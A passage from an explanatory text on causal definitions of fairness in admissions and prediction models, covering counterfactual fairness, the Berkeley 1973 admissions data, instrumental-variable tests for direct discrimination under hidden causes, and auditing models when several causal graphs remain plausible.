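| Direct part of the gap | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Indirect part | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Spurious part | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Without the bonus, the 6-point gap is entirely indirect in one graph and entirely spurious in the other. The bonus adds a direct part of −6 points, which offsets the original gap and brings the total to zero in both graphs. Plečko and Bareinboim prove more generally that, for prediction models, closing the overall gap during training is almost never enough to ensure acceptable values for the causal measures.

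Most real gaps probably have several sources. If S causes a share λ of this 6-point gap, the applicant's counterfactual score is 50 + 6λ. Without the bonus, the violation of counterfactual fairness is 6λ points, and the gap divides into an indirect part of 6λ and a spurious part of 6(1 − λ). λ can be below 0 or above 1. If S lowers scores by 10 points and a common cause raises group 1's average by 4, λ is 10/6 and the violation is 10 points, which is larger than the gap itself.

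Kusner and colleagues give an example from car insurance in which ignoring S makes a rule unfair. Drivers of one race are more likely to buy red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. Race has no effect on aggressiveness or accidents, so an insurer that charges more for red cars charges that race more for no good reason. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race in effect sets prices by aggressiveness alone, which is counterfactually fair. But this remedy works only if race affects the choice of car. If people in one region prefer red cars and that race happens to live there, adding race to the formula creates an effect of race on prices.

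Outcome fairness depends on the arrow in the same way. Suppose an admitted student with score x graduates from the college with probability x/100, whatever their group, and rejected applicants don't graduate from it. Without the bonus, the applicant's chance of graduating is 0.50 × 0.50 = 25%. If S causes the gap, her counterfactual self's chance is 0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 31%. The bonus gives them the same chance of admission but raises her chance of graduating only to 0.56 × 0.50 = 28%, because it doesn't change how well she has learned the material. So the rule with the bonus has action fairness but not outcome fairness.

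### Counterfactual fairness and demographic parity

If S causes the whole gap, the rule with the bonus meets both demographic parity and counterfactual fairness, and the rule without it fails both. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that the two criteria are nearly equivalent in general. They claim that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who helped write the original paper on counterfactual fairness, rejects this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* and shows that neither criterion implies the other unless the analyst adds causal assumptions.

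The first implication fails when there is a common cause. In the example, the rule without the bonus is then counterfactually fair, even though admission rates differ by 6 points. Counterfactual fairness allows a rule to depend on variables that cause S or are merely correlated with it, such as region.

Fawkes and colleagues understood the original paper to require that analysts treat the causes of a sensitive attribute as sensitive too. Silva replies that it never did, and takes the blame for a confusing paragraph. The definition leaves its users to make the value judgement of whether to protect people against the influence of their region as well as their race. A college that objects to the regional advantage can add region to the sensitive attributes, and the rule without the bonus then fails the definition.

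For the second implication, Silva assumes that S has no common cause with the scores and gives a counterexample. Suppose scores in both groups follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Each person has a score they would get in group 0 and another they would get in group 1. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. An applicant in group 1 who scores 50 is 4 points below her group's average, so her expected score in group 0 is

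60 + ρ · (50 − 54) = 60 − 4ρ

That is 56 if ρ = 1, 58 if ρ = 0.5 and 60 if ρ = 0. With the bonus her actual chance is 56%, so the rule is fair to her only if ρ = 1. Demographic parity holds for any value of ρ.

Data can't reveal ρ, because even an experiment that assigned S at random would show only one score per person. Kusner and colleagues had already warned that even data from interventions on every variable generally can't refute the structural equations behind a counterfactual. Silva traces the error in Rosenblatt and Witter's proof to this problem, because the proof treats a quantity calculated from the data as if it were a person's real background factor.

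To check counterfactual fairness, an analyst therefore needs to know how much of the gap S causes and how each person's two scores relate. The analyst may be able to learn how much S causes from evidence outside the dataset, but usually has to assume how the two scores relate.

### A rule that is fair in both graphs

A college that can't tell whether S affects scores might look for a rule that is counterfactually fair in either case. If S has no effect, fairness requires the same chance at each score for both groups, so one function π(x) describes the whole rule. If S lowers every score by 6 points, fairness also requires that an applicant in group 1 with score x has the same chance as one in group 0 with score x + 6. Together these give

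π(x + 6) = π(x)

A rule can satisfy this by repeating itself every 6 points, for example by admitting people with scores of 48 to 50, rejecting those with 51 to 53, and admitting those with 54 to 56. No college would want that, so suppose we also require that a higher score never reduces an applicant's chance of admission. Because people with 50 and 56 have the same chance, so does everyone in between. The same is true from 56 to 62 and so on, so the chance must be constant over the whole range of scores, which makes a lottery the only acceptable rule that is fair in both graphs.

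If every λ from 0 to 1 is possible, fairness requires π(x + 6λ) = π(x) for every such λ, and even the repeating rules fail this requirement.

A college that accepts small violations has more options. With a bonus of b points, the violation of counterfactual fairness is the difference between 6λ and b. A bonus of 3 points limits the violation to 3 points for any λ from 0 to 1, whereas it could reach 6 points with no bonus or with the full 6-point bonus. The college could also halve the weight of the score by setting each applicant's chance, in percent, halfway between their score and 57. That limits the violation to 3 points without using S, but the score then matters less for every applicant.

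### When counterfactual scores vary

In an example from *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), race affects applicants' educational opportunities, which affect both their preparation for college and their test scores. The college sees only race and the test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that if people with any given score could have had any other score as a member of the other group, the college must give everyone the same chance of admission to satisfy a causal definition of fairness.

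A version with scores of 40, 50 and 60 shows how the proof works. Suppose the highest chance the college gives anyone is 70%, and members of group 0 who score 60 get it. As members of group 1, some of them would have scored 40, some 50 and some 60. Fairness requires that their chances in that group also average 70%. Since 70% is the maximum, every score in group 1 must get exactly 70%. Members of group 0 who score 40 would therefore have a 70% chance in group 1 whatever they scored there, so fairness requires that they get 70% in group 0 too.

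The general theorem covers a finite set of covariate combinations, all of which occur. Let Z be the part of the covariates that S doesn't affect. If, across groups, any combination can be the counterfactual of any other with the same Z, then a fair rule can depend only on Z. For example, if the college also knows applicants' ages, and race has no connection with age, it may admit people by age but not by test score. Nilforoshan and colleagues think this is an unintended result of the mathematics.

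They also simulated 100,000 applicants to a college that values both graduation and diversity. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery, but another policy with the same number of places produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. The paper proves a similar result for almost every distribution of covariates and counterfactuals, under mild conditions. For any counterfactually fair policy, there is another that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer, however much weight each puts on diversity.

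Nilforoshan and colleagues point out an exception to the theorem on equal chances. If changing race shifts every score by the same amount, the college can use cut-offs that differ by that amount, such as 56 for group 0 and 50 for group 1, which is also why the 6-point bonus works. The researchers expect such cases to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complex ways that differ between people. But even then, a college that doesn't know whether S affects scores must again use a lottery, because the two graphs require different cut-offs.

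One way around the theorem is to use information that the covariates don't contain. Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of variables that S doesn't affect, including background factors, is counterfactually fair. If the college could observe an applicant's determination directly, it could select on that. Wang and colleagues assume that a person's recorded S and X determine the background factor exactly. Each person then has only one counterfactual score, so the theorem no longer applies. This makes useful policies possible again, but it does so by ruling out the variation that Nilforoshan and colleagues consider normal.

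The theorem also doesn't apply to a weaker criterion used by some researchers, which requires equal treatment only on average among people who share a few chosen covariates. A rule can meet this criterion without being a lottery, although by the paper's other result, decision-makers would usually still prefer a different policy. Silva, replying to other critics, separates predictions from decisions. A college can make counterfactually fair predictions of success and then pursue other aims when it allocates places, such as a minimum intake of students from some background. Nilforoshan and colleagues deliberately study the decisions, so Silva's reply doesn't make the final admissions counterfactually fair.

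I think the theorem is strong evidence against requiring exact counterfactual fairness from a rule based on recorded covariates. It is weaker evidence against using the criterion to measure violations, because it doesn't cover rules whose violations are small. If an applicant's two scores usually differ by about 6 points and seldom by 40, a college can still give higher scores a moderate advantage while keeping most violations small.

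### Calculating the counterfactual covariates

To measure a violation, an analyst needs a value for x′. Bian and colleagues use the formula that gave Nancy her male score of 50:

x′ = x + θ(s′) − θ(s)

The split into a group average θ(s) and a personal remainder fits any dataset with finite averages, because the remainder is whatever is left after subtracting the average. The causal assumption is that a person's remainder would stay the same if their S were different, and the data can't confirm that.

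In the example, the formula gives a counterfactual score of 56 whatever the value of λ, because it treats the whole difference in averages as an effect of S. An analyst who uses it will always report that the rule without the bonus fails by 6 points and that the bonus fixes the problem. But the rule with the bonus violates counterfactual fairness by 6(1 − λ) points, and if S has no effect on scores, the method creates the entire violation.

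The formula can also be wrong about individuals even when it is right about the average. Suppose S causes the whole gap, but half of group 1 lose 12 points and the other half lose nothing. The formula gives each of them 6 extra points, which is too few for half of them and too many for the rest. Kusner and colleagues make a related objection to criteria that only require S to have no average effect, since strong discrimination against half the population could cancel out equally strong favouritism towards the other half.

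Kusner and colleagues used a similar calculation to predict first-year grades for 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They believed that race and sex affected every available covariate, so they could not choose unaffected ones. Instead, they predicted each student's college grades and admission test score from race and sex, subtracted these predictions from the actual values, and used the remainders. The typical prediction error was 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that left out race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. Another model, which inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge" from the grades and scores, had an error of 0.929.

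The loss of accuracy is small, but whether the predictions become fairer depends on the arrows. If part of the racial gap in test scores comes from differences in family region or income that aren't effects of the student's race, the subtraction removes too much. Kusner and colleagues tested the two ordinary models for counterfactual unfairness on students generated from their own fitted model, and that test can't reveal a wrong arrow.

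Silva defends this kind of model against Fawkes and colleagues' objection that it would treat the disabled applicant in their example as merely average. Suppose two applicants each score 50, one in group 1 and one in group 0. If being in group 1 lowers scores by 6 points, the first would have scored 56 in group 0, and the second would have scored 44 in group 1. A rule that averages each applicant's actual and counterfactual scores gives the first 53 and the second 47, so the first is rated higher for having overcome more. But the size of the correction depends on the model. If only exceptional disabled people apply, the gap among applicants understates the effect of the disability, and a correction based on that gap is too small.

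Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, relax the assumption about remainders. They allow S to change the spread and shape of a covariate's distribution as well as its average. Their method keeps a person's rank: someone at the 30th percentile of their own group gets the value at the 30th percentile of the other. In symbols,

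x′ = F_{s′}⁻¹(F_s(x))

where F_s(x) is the share of group s with a value of x or less, and F_{s′}⁻¹ turns a share back into a value for the other group. Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 8 points in group 1 and 12 in group 0, and both distributions are normal. A score of 50 in group 1 is then half a standard deviation below the average. Half a standard deviation below the average in group 0 is 54, whereas the older formula gives 56.

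Zhang and colleagues assume that each covariate increases strictly with its background factor, whatever the person's attribute. They prove that this condition is strictly weaker than assuming additive remainders. They apply it to decisions over time, in which a person's earlier covariates and treatments affect later ones, and match ranks among people with the same recent history.

The method still makes the strong assumption that each covariate's background factor is a single number, so two people with the same S and the same score must also have the same counterfactual score. In Silva's example this means ρ = 1. The method would be wrong about a group in which half the people lose 12 points and half lose none, unless those losses left everyone's rank the same. Zhang and colleagues also assume that only factors outside the model cause the sensitive attribute. Estimating the ranks from each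 group's data also requires those factors to be unrelated to the covariates' background factors. If a common cause produces the 6-point gap and the groups have the same spread, rank matching still turns a score of 50 into 56.

The motivating case is PowerED, a 12-week programme for patients at risk of misusing opioids. Each week, an algorithm uses patients' reports of pain and opioid use to choose between a short automated call, a longer one and a conversation with a counsellor. Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons, so the algorithm may underestimate their need for a counsellor. If ethnicity changes how patients report pain, matching ranks can correct for it. But if the Hispanic patients in the programme have less pain because they are younger, the same correction exaggerates their counterfactual pain scores. Two patients of the same age and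 in equal pain could then get different calls because of their ethnicity.

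## Testing for direct discrimination with hidden common causes: the Berkeley admissions data

We can test whether a committee treats women differently from men with the same record without working out what record a woman would have had as a man. The test is difficult because something unrecorded may affect both the record and the decision. The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. Here S is the applicant's sex (0 for men, 1 for women), X is the department they applied to, and A is whether they were admitted.

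### A gap that vanishes inside the departments

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, studied 12,763 applications to 101 departments at their own university, Berkeley. The university admitted 3,738 of 8,442 men (44.3%) and 1,494 of 4,321 women (34.6%). If sex had been unrelated to admission, about 277 more women would have got in.

Because departments largely choose their own students, Bickel and colleagues looked for the departments responsible for the shortfall of 277 women. They set aside 16 departments that had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Of the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, but their combined shortfall was only 26 women, far below 277. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64 men.

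The explanation was that women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to get into. They made up almost two thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. Bickel and colleagues illustrate the effect with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half of its 400 male and half of its 200 female applicants, and "social warfare" admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, yet the university admits 45% of men and 38% of women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within every subgroup.

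*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* (Freedman, Pisani and Purves, 1998) gives the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments, which received over a third of the applications.

| Department | Men applying | Women applying | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 108 | 62% | 82% |
| B | 560 | 25 | 63% | 68% |
| C | 325 | 593 | 37% | 34% |
| D | 417 | 375 | 33% | 35% |
| E | 191 | 393 | 28% | 24% |
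| F | 373 | 341 | 6% | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 1,835 | 45% | 30% |

Freedman and colleagues average the six departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its total number of applicants, men and women combined. The weighted averages are 39% for men and 43% for women. For the whole campus, Bickel and colleagues calculated how many women would have been admitted if each department had admitted women at its overall rate. The actual number was 60 higher, and chance would produce an excess that large about three times in a thousand.

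Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell concluded that the admissions committees had been fair on the whole, and that the 10-point gap originated earlier in life. Girls received less preparation in mathematics, and the departments that required less mathematics had more applicants per place.

### The test when nothing is hidden

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl quotes an American appeals court on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". In the Berkeley data, department is the only other recorded factor that can be held the same when comparing men and women.

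Bhadane and colleagues compare four versions of the claim that sex has no direct effect:

- Observational: within each department, men and women have equal admission rates.
- Interventional: if everybody applied to the same department, setting everybody's sex to "man" or to "woman" would give the same admission rate.
- Counterfactual: if an applicant's department stayed fixed, changing her sex would never change the decision about her.
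- Graphical: there is no arrow from S to A.

The counterfactual and graphical versions are equivalent. They imply the interventional version, which implies the observational one. Not all of the converses hold. For example, the paper's coin-tossing committee admits both sexes at the same rates, although sex affects every decision.

Even so, Bhadane and colleagues prove that all four versions allow the same distributions of the data if the variables have no hidden common causes. All four can therefore be tested by checking whether A is independent of S given X. If men's and women's admission rates within some department differ by more than chance can explain, all four versions are false. If the rates don't differ, the data support only the observational version, and the other three remain undecidable.

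The data can also satisfy the test when one sex is missing from them. Suppose only men apply, all to one department, and it admits 10% of them. Sex can't help predict admission when every applicant is a man, so the test finds no discrimination, even if the department would have admitted 90% of women.

Each department needs to be examined separately because biases in opposite directions can cancel. In a variation on Bickel and colleagues' invented university, machismatics admits 250 men and 50 women, which is 50 women too few, while social warfare admits 200 women and no men, which is 50 women too many. Their campus-wide measure is then zero. The natural direct effect has the same weakness because it also averages over departments. A test of conditional independence would detect both biases.

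Bhadane and colleagues describe the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to reject conditional independence, but the original figures are less clear-cut. Bickel and colleagues combined the results of the 85 departments in two ways, ignoring the direction of the differences. If sex and admission had been unrelated in every department, results this extreme would have had a probability of 2.9% by one method and 0.06% by the other. Department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points higher than men, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. If there are no hidden common causes, the data are evidence of a direct effect in at least some departments, often one that favoured women. Bickel and colleagues thought most of the committees that favoured women were trying to make up for long-standing shortages of women in their fields.

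### Kruskal's objection

In an exchange with Bickel published in a 1977 book, the statistician William Kruskal objected that none of this follows if department choice and admission share a hidden cause. According to Bhadane and colleagues, Kruskal showed with an example that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, could make the department-by-department analysis wrong.

For example, a hypothetical university has two departments and 400 applicants of each sex, half of them from within the state. Department 1 prefers in-state applicants and Department 2 prefers out-of-state applicants.

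| | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1, from the state | 50 | 80% | 150 | 60% |
| Department 1, from elsewhere | 150 | 40% | 50 | 20% |
| **Department 1, everybody** | 200 | 50% | 200 | 50% |
| Department 2, from the state | 150 | 40% | 50 | 20% |
| Department 2, from elsewhere | 50 | 80% | 150 | 60% |
| **Department 2, everybody** | 200 | 50% | 200 | 50% |

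In both departments, a woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than that of a man from the same place. An analyst who doesn't know where applicants live sees a 50% admission rate for both men and women in each department, and finds no sign of discrimination. The women happen to apply to departments where their residence helps them, and this hides the penalty for being a woman.

A hidden cause can also create a difference without discrimination. If both departments admitted women at the same rates as men with the same residence status, Department 1 would still admit 70% of its female applicants and 50% of its male applicants, because more of the women are local. In both cases department choice is a collider, so sex and residence are associated within each department even though they are unrelated among all applicants.

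Bickel and colleagues had to assume that men and women who apply in the same discipline don't differ in anything that legitimately matters for admission. They admitted that this was "clearly false in its most extensive sense", since men and women had not had equal preparation for every field. The 82% admission rate for women in Department A may mean that the department favoured women, or that the 108 women who applied there, alongside 825 men, were unusually well qualified. In the second case, the department could even have been holding women to a higher standard.

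### An inequality that allows for a hidden cause

Some data can reveal a direct effect even when there may be a hidden cause. This example uses one department at each of two invented universities, North and South. The percentages are shares of all the men, or all the women, who applied to that university. The remaining applicants chose other departments.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Men who applied to the department and got in | 70% | 40% |
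| Men who applied and didn't get in | 10% | 20% |
| Women who applied and got in | 10% | 20% |
| Women who applied and didn't get in | 60% | 30% |

Assume that the men and women at North are alike in any hidden qualities that matter to the committee, and suppose that sex has no direct effect on admission. Since 70% of the men applied to the department and got in, at least 70% of men would get in if they all applied, and the same must be true of women. But 60% of the women applied and were rejected, so at least 60% of women would be rejected if they all applied. These two shares of women add up to 130%, which is impossible. Sex must therefore have a direct effect, whatever led people to choose the department.

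In symbols, let A_x be the decision an applicant would get if we set her department to x. If S has no direct effect on A, then A_x doesn't depend on the sex the committee sees. For each department x, decision a and sex s,

P(X = x, A = a | S = s) = P(X = x, A_x = a | S = s)
≤ P(A_x = a | S = s)
= P(A_x = a)

The first line holds because people who applied to x received the decision A_x. The second holds because the people who applied to x and would get decision a there are a subset of everyone who would get decision a there. The third requires S to be independent of A_x.

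The last expression is the same for both sexes, so it is at least as large as the larger of the two starting probabilities. Adding up over admission and rejection gives

Σ_a max_s P(X = x, A = a | S = s) ≤ Σ_a P(A_x = a) = 1 for every x

Pearl published this condition in 1995 as the instrumental-variable inequality. An instrumental variable influences a treatment and can influence the result only through that treatment. In a drug trial, the coin toss that decides who is offered the drug can be an instrument, even if some patients don't take it. At Berkeley, sex corresponds to the coin toss, department to the drug and admission to recovery. Saying that sex has no direct effect on admission then amounts to saying that sex is a valid instrument, so a test of instruments also tests for direct discrimination.

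The sum is 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 at North, which violates the inequality, and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 at South, which satisfies it. South's department admits 67% of its male applicants and 40% of its female applicants, so with enough applicants, a test of conditional independence would detect a direct effect there. But if there may be a hidden common cause, we can't tell from the same figures whether there is a direct effect.

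Bhadane and colleagues prove that when S and A have two values each and there are finitely many departments, any distribution that satisfies the inequality for every department could have come from a university where sex has no direct effect. They also prove that the interventional, counterfactual and graphical versions of the claim again lead to the same test. But Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing Partially-Identifiable Causal Queries Using Ternary Tests* that with more than two groups, such as several categories of race, data can satisfy the inequality even though no model without a direct effect could have produced them.

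### Which hidden causes break the test

The derivation requires S to be independent of A_x, but it doesn't depend on why men and women choose different departments. Sex may affect the choice, or a hidden common cause may link the two. As long as that cause affects admission only through the department, S is still independent of A_x. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know whether there is an arrow from S to X.

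Other hidden causes do matter. Suppose everybody applies to one department, which admits all local applicants and nobody else. If 90% of one racial group and 10% of another are local, then 90% of the first group apply and are admitted, while 90% of the second apply and are rejected. These two proportions add up to 1.8, even though the department ignores race. Region affects both race and admission in this example, so race is not independent of A_x.

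| Hidden common cause | Can unequal rates within a department prove a direct effect? | Can a violated inequality prove one? |
|---|---|---|
| Of S and X only | Yes | Yes |
| Of X and A only | No | Yes |
| One of S and X, and a separate one of X and A | No | Yes |
| Of S and A, or of all three | No | No |

Bhadane and colleagues assume more than the derivation needs. Their model allows a hidden common cause of department and admission, but not of sex and department or of sex and admission. They also assume no selection into the data. Such selection can also make S and A_x dependent.

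In this test, a "direct" effect is any effect that doesn't pass through the department. Bhadane and colleagues mention an applicant's technical skill as one of the hidden causes. If girls get worse teaching in mathematics and this lowers their skill, sex affects admission through skill, even if the committee never looks at an applicant's sex. A direct effect inferred from a violation of the inequality would include that path. Defining S as the sex the committee perceives doesn't remove the problem, because sex from birth would then be a common cause of S and skill.

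### How large the direct effect could be

The same reasoning gives a range for the size of the effect. The controlled direct effect for department x is the change in the admission rate if we set everybody's department to x and then changed everybody's sex from man to woman:

P(A = 1 | do(S = 1), do(X = x)) − P(A = 1 | do(S = 0), do(X = x))

At North, 70% of men applied to the department and got in, 10% applied and were rejected, and 20% went elsewhere. If all the men had applied, between 70% and 90% would have got in, depending on how many of the other 20% got in. For women, the range is 10% to 40%. The effect of being a woman on the chance of admission must therefore lie between 10 − 90 = −80 and 40 − 70 = −30 percentage points, a reduction of at least 30 points.

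At South, the range is 40% to 80% for men and 20% to 70% for women. The effect can be anything from 20 − 80 = −60 points to 70 − 40 = +30 points, which includes both zero and a large penalty for women.

In general, the lower limit is

P(X = x, A = 1 | S = 1) + P(X = x, A = 0 | S = 0) − 1

and the upper limit is

1 − P(X = x, A = 0 | S = 1) − P(X = x, A = 1 | S = 0)

Bhadane and colleagues point out that the instrumental-variable inequality holds exactly when zero lies between these limits for every department. The distance between the limits is the share of men who applied to other departments plus the share of women who did, so a department that attracts few of a university's applicants has a very wide range. If we treat Berkeley's six largest departments as the whole university, the range for Department A is −84 to +80 percentage points.

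### The verdict on Berkeley

Bhadane and colleagues applied the inequality to the six largest departments using a Bayesian test. Such a test starts from a prior (a spread of probability over the possible true frequencies) and updates it with the data. The frequencies here are those of the 24 combinations of sex, department and decision, and the prior favoured none of them. After updating the prior, the researchers drew a million sets of plausible frequencies, none of which violated the inequality. The confidence interval for the probability that the true frequencies satisfy the inequality runs from 0.9999963 to 1.

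They conclude that one cannot determine from these data whether the 1973 admissions were fair. The committees may have ignored sex, or they may have discriminated in a way that a hidden cause conceals.

The conclusion held up in Bhadane and colleagues' checks. A standard significance test didn't reject the inequality either, and the interval stayed the same when they varied the prior's strength parameter from 0.01 to 100,000. The upper end of that range isn't much of a check, because the prior then acts like 100,000 imaginary applicants added to each of the 24 combinations. Those applicants satisfy the inequality by themselves and far outnumber the 4,526 real ones. Using only six departments is a form of selection, but Bhadane and colleagues argue that it can't change the verdict, because allowing for selection only adds possible explanations.

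The Berkeley data would have satisfied the inequality whatever the admissions committees decided. A department violates it only if the share of all male applicants it admits and the share of all female applicants it rejects, or the reverse, add up to more than 100%. This is impossible unless the shares of all men and all women who apply to that department add up to more than 100%. The highest total at Berkeley is 44%, in Department C, where 12% of the men and 32% of the women applied. All six departments could have admitted every man and rejected every woman without violating the inequality.

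Committees that ignore sex could produce such a pattern only if every man happened to choose a department that would accept him and every woman one that would reject her. Almost nobody would believe this explanation, but the inequality allows it because it puts no limit on the strength of the hidden cause. So "undecidable" is right if any hidden cause is possible, but it is not evidence that the 1973 committees treated applicants fairly. An analyst who is willing to limit the hidden cause can learn more, as Gaebler and colleagues did for prosecutors when they calculated how informative a missing factor would have to be to overturn their result.

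### Distinctions for doctoral students

Bhadane and colleagues ran the same test on data that Thijs Bol collected on 5,239 doctoral students at a large Dutch university between 2011 and 2021. The university awarded the distinction "cum laude" to 6.57% of the men and 3.68% of the women. Unlike Berkeley's gap, this one remains among students in the same academic field. If field and distinction have no hidden common cause, the university's awards are unfair by all four versions of the claim.

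The verdict changes to "undecidable" if we allow for a hidden cause, such as a talent that leads students into certain fields and also impresses examiners. Again, none of a million draws violated the inequality.

This test was also very unlikely to give a different result, because distinctions are rare. The share of one sex that is in a given field and receives a distinction can't exceed 6.57%. For the sum to exceed 1, more than 93% of the other sex would have to be in that field and not receive a distinction. Bol's data also include the sex of the supervisors and committee members, which Bhadane and colleagues left out of their analysis.

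### Three possible answers

An ordinary statistical test either rejects a claim or fails to reject it, and readers easily take a failure to reject as support. Bhadane and colleagues (2026) propose tests with a third possible result, "unidentifiable", for data that are compatible with the claim being either true or false.

One of their examples is whether a treatment would succeed for at least a certain share of patients if everybody took it. Suppose 60% of patients took the treatment and recovered, 10% took it and didn't recover, and 30% didn't take it. If everybody took it, the success rate would be between 60% and 90%. The answer is "yes" for a threshold of 50%, "no" for 95%, and "unidentifiable" for 75%.

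When there may be a hidden common cause, the data can show that sex has a direct effect, as at North, or leave the question open, as at South and Berkeley. They can never show that sex has no direct effect, because any figures that satisfy the inequality could also have come from a committee that discriminates.

An experiment with randomly assigned names, as in the CV experiments, could reveal more about direct discrimination because the names would be unrelated to any hidden cause of department choice and admission, but nobody can now run one on the admissions committees of 1973.

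## Auditing a model when several graphs remain plausible

An auditor can test whether a prediction model uses S directly by changing S in a record, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the prediction changes. Testing for counterfactual fairness is harder, because the covariates may have to change along with S, and how they should change depends on the graph.

Kusner and colleagues tested their law school models with a single fitted graph. The predicted grades shifted when race changed but barely moved when sex changed. In that graph, the weights from sex to college grades were 0.93 for men and 1.06 for women, and the weights to the admission test were both 1.1, so changing sex had little effect on the college grades and test scores that the models received. Under a graph with different arrows, the same models might have failed the test for sex.

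A version of the calculus example shows how much can depend on one arrow. Suppose the college admits everyone who took calculus, and it now records region (U). As before, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 grew up in the region with well-funded schools, where two thirds of pupils take calculus, compared with one third elsewhere. Race and calculus are independent given region, so a discovery algorithm returns S — U — X. Pupils take calculus after growing up somewhere, which gives U → X and leaves two graphs:

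- S → U → X: race affects where families can live. If everybody belonged to group 0, the college would admit 60%, and if everybody belonged to group 1, it would admit 40%.
- S ← U → X: the history of each region accounts for its racial make-up. Changing people's race would leave the admission rate the same.

The rule and the files are the same under both graphs, but the effect of race on admission is 20 percentage points in one and zero in the other. Researchers have tried several ways to handle this doubt. Some methods train a new model, and others measure the fairness of an existing one.

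| Strategy | What it assumes | What it returns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only definite non-descendants of S | The equivalence class is correct | A model that is fair in every graph in the class | Accuracy, and sometimes every covariate |
| Require approximate fairness in every candidate graph | The true graph is among the candidates | A model with a limited violation in each graph | One unlikely graph can determine the result |
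| Average over discovered graphs | The weights given to the graphs are sensible | An average violation and an interval | The average can hide a graph in which the model is unfair |
| Penalise the effect of S in a partly known graph | There are no hidden common causes | A model that uses all the covariates but depends less on S | Some accuracy, and reliance on estimated effects |
| Bound the effect of hidden causes | The graph shows where hidden causes can act | A range for the violation | The range may be too wide to be useful |

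### Leaving out whatever S might affect

In the example, region and calculus are both possible descendants of race, so a college that used only definite non-descendants would have no covariates left. Zuo and colleagues (2024) also found no definite non-descendants among the recorded features in a real dataset of 32,581 borrowers, with age as the sensitive attribute.

Li and colleagues used three other datasets to compare a model with every variable to one restricted to definite non-descendants of S. For each dataset they learned a mixed graph, picked a compatible graph at random to serve as the truth, and then learned the graph again from separate batches of data. The restriction raised prediction error most in the Adult dataset, with sex as S, where error rose from 0.433 to 0.611 and unfairness fell from 0.506 to 0.187. In the Open University's data on students, with disability as S, error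 rose only from 0.502 to 0.503 and unfairness fell from 0.088 to 0.029. In the COMPAS records, with race as S, error rose from 0.256 to 0.263, but unfairness fell only from 0.273 to 0.238. If the learned graphs had been correct, the restricted model's unfairness would have been zero in all three cases.

### Fairness in every graph, in most graphs or on average

In 2017, Chris Russell, Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed training one model against several causal models at once. As Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, they drew up the candidate causal models by hand and aimed for approximate counterfactual fairness in all of them. For a decision rule, the requirement is

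|π(s, x) − π(s′, x′_g)| ≤ ε for every person and every candidate graph g

where x′_g stands for the person's counterfactual covariates in graph g, and ε is the largest violation we are willing to accept.

For the college with the 6-point gap in test scores, only a lottery achieves ε = 0, while a 3-point bonus for group 1 is enough for ε = 3. For ε = 2, the college would have to reduce the weight of the score to two thirds and give group 1 a 2-point bonus. An applicant in group 1 is then 2/3 × 6 − 2 = 2 points worse off than her counterfactual self if S causes the gap, and 2 points better off if it doesn't.

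If no useful model is fair in every graph, we might ask for fairness in most of them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off for recourse, which is advice to people a model has rejected on what to change to get a better decision. For example, a mortgage applicant might get approved by saving more or reducing her debt. If the data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, the least demanding advice under each graph may fail under the other, but advice to change both may work under either.

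The researchers compared advice that must work in every candidate graph with advice that must work only in graphs making up a given share of the total weight. In one simulation with 20 variables, the stricter method found advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and the advice actually worked for 251 of them (74%). The relaxed method found advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184 (42%).

They also warn against averaging a model's outputs over graphs, because a large success in one graph can offset failures in others. The same can happen in a fairness audit. With the 3-point bonus, the college disadvantages an applicant in group 1 by 3 points in one graph and favours her by 3 points in the other, so the average is zero even though the rule is unfair in both graphs.

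### Discovering the graph many times

Valério and colleagues let an algorithm produce the candidates. Their method audits an existing model in five steps.

1. **Resample the data.** The auditor draws many bootstrap samples, each made by picking records at random from the training data with replacement. Some people appear twice in a sample and others not at all.
2. **List the graphs.** A discovery algorithm called BOSS returns a mixed graph for each sample. The auditor can forbid certain arrows or specify which variables come first. Every graph compatible with a mixed graph goes into a common pool.
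3. **Measure how much the graphs disagree.** If an arrow e appears in a share p of the pool, its entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The auditor adds up the entropies of all the arrows that appear at least once and divides by their number times log 2. An arrow found in half the graphs then scores 1, one found in 90% scores 0.47, and one found in all of them scores 0.
4. **Generate counterfactuals.** The auditor fits structural equations to each graph and computes each person's counterfactual covariates, which may differ from graph to graph.
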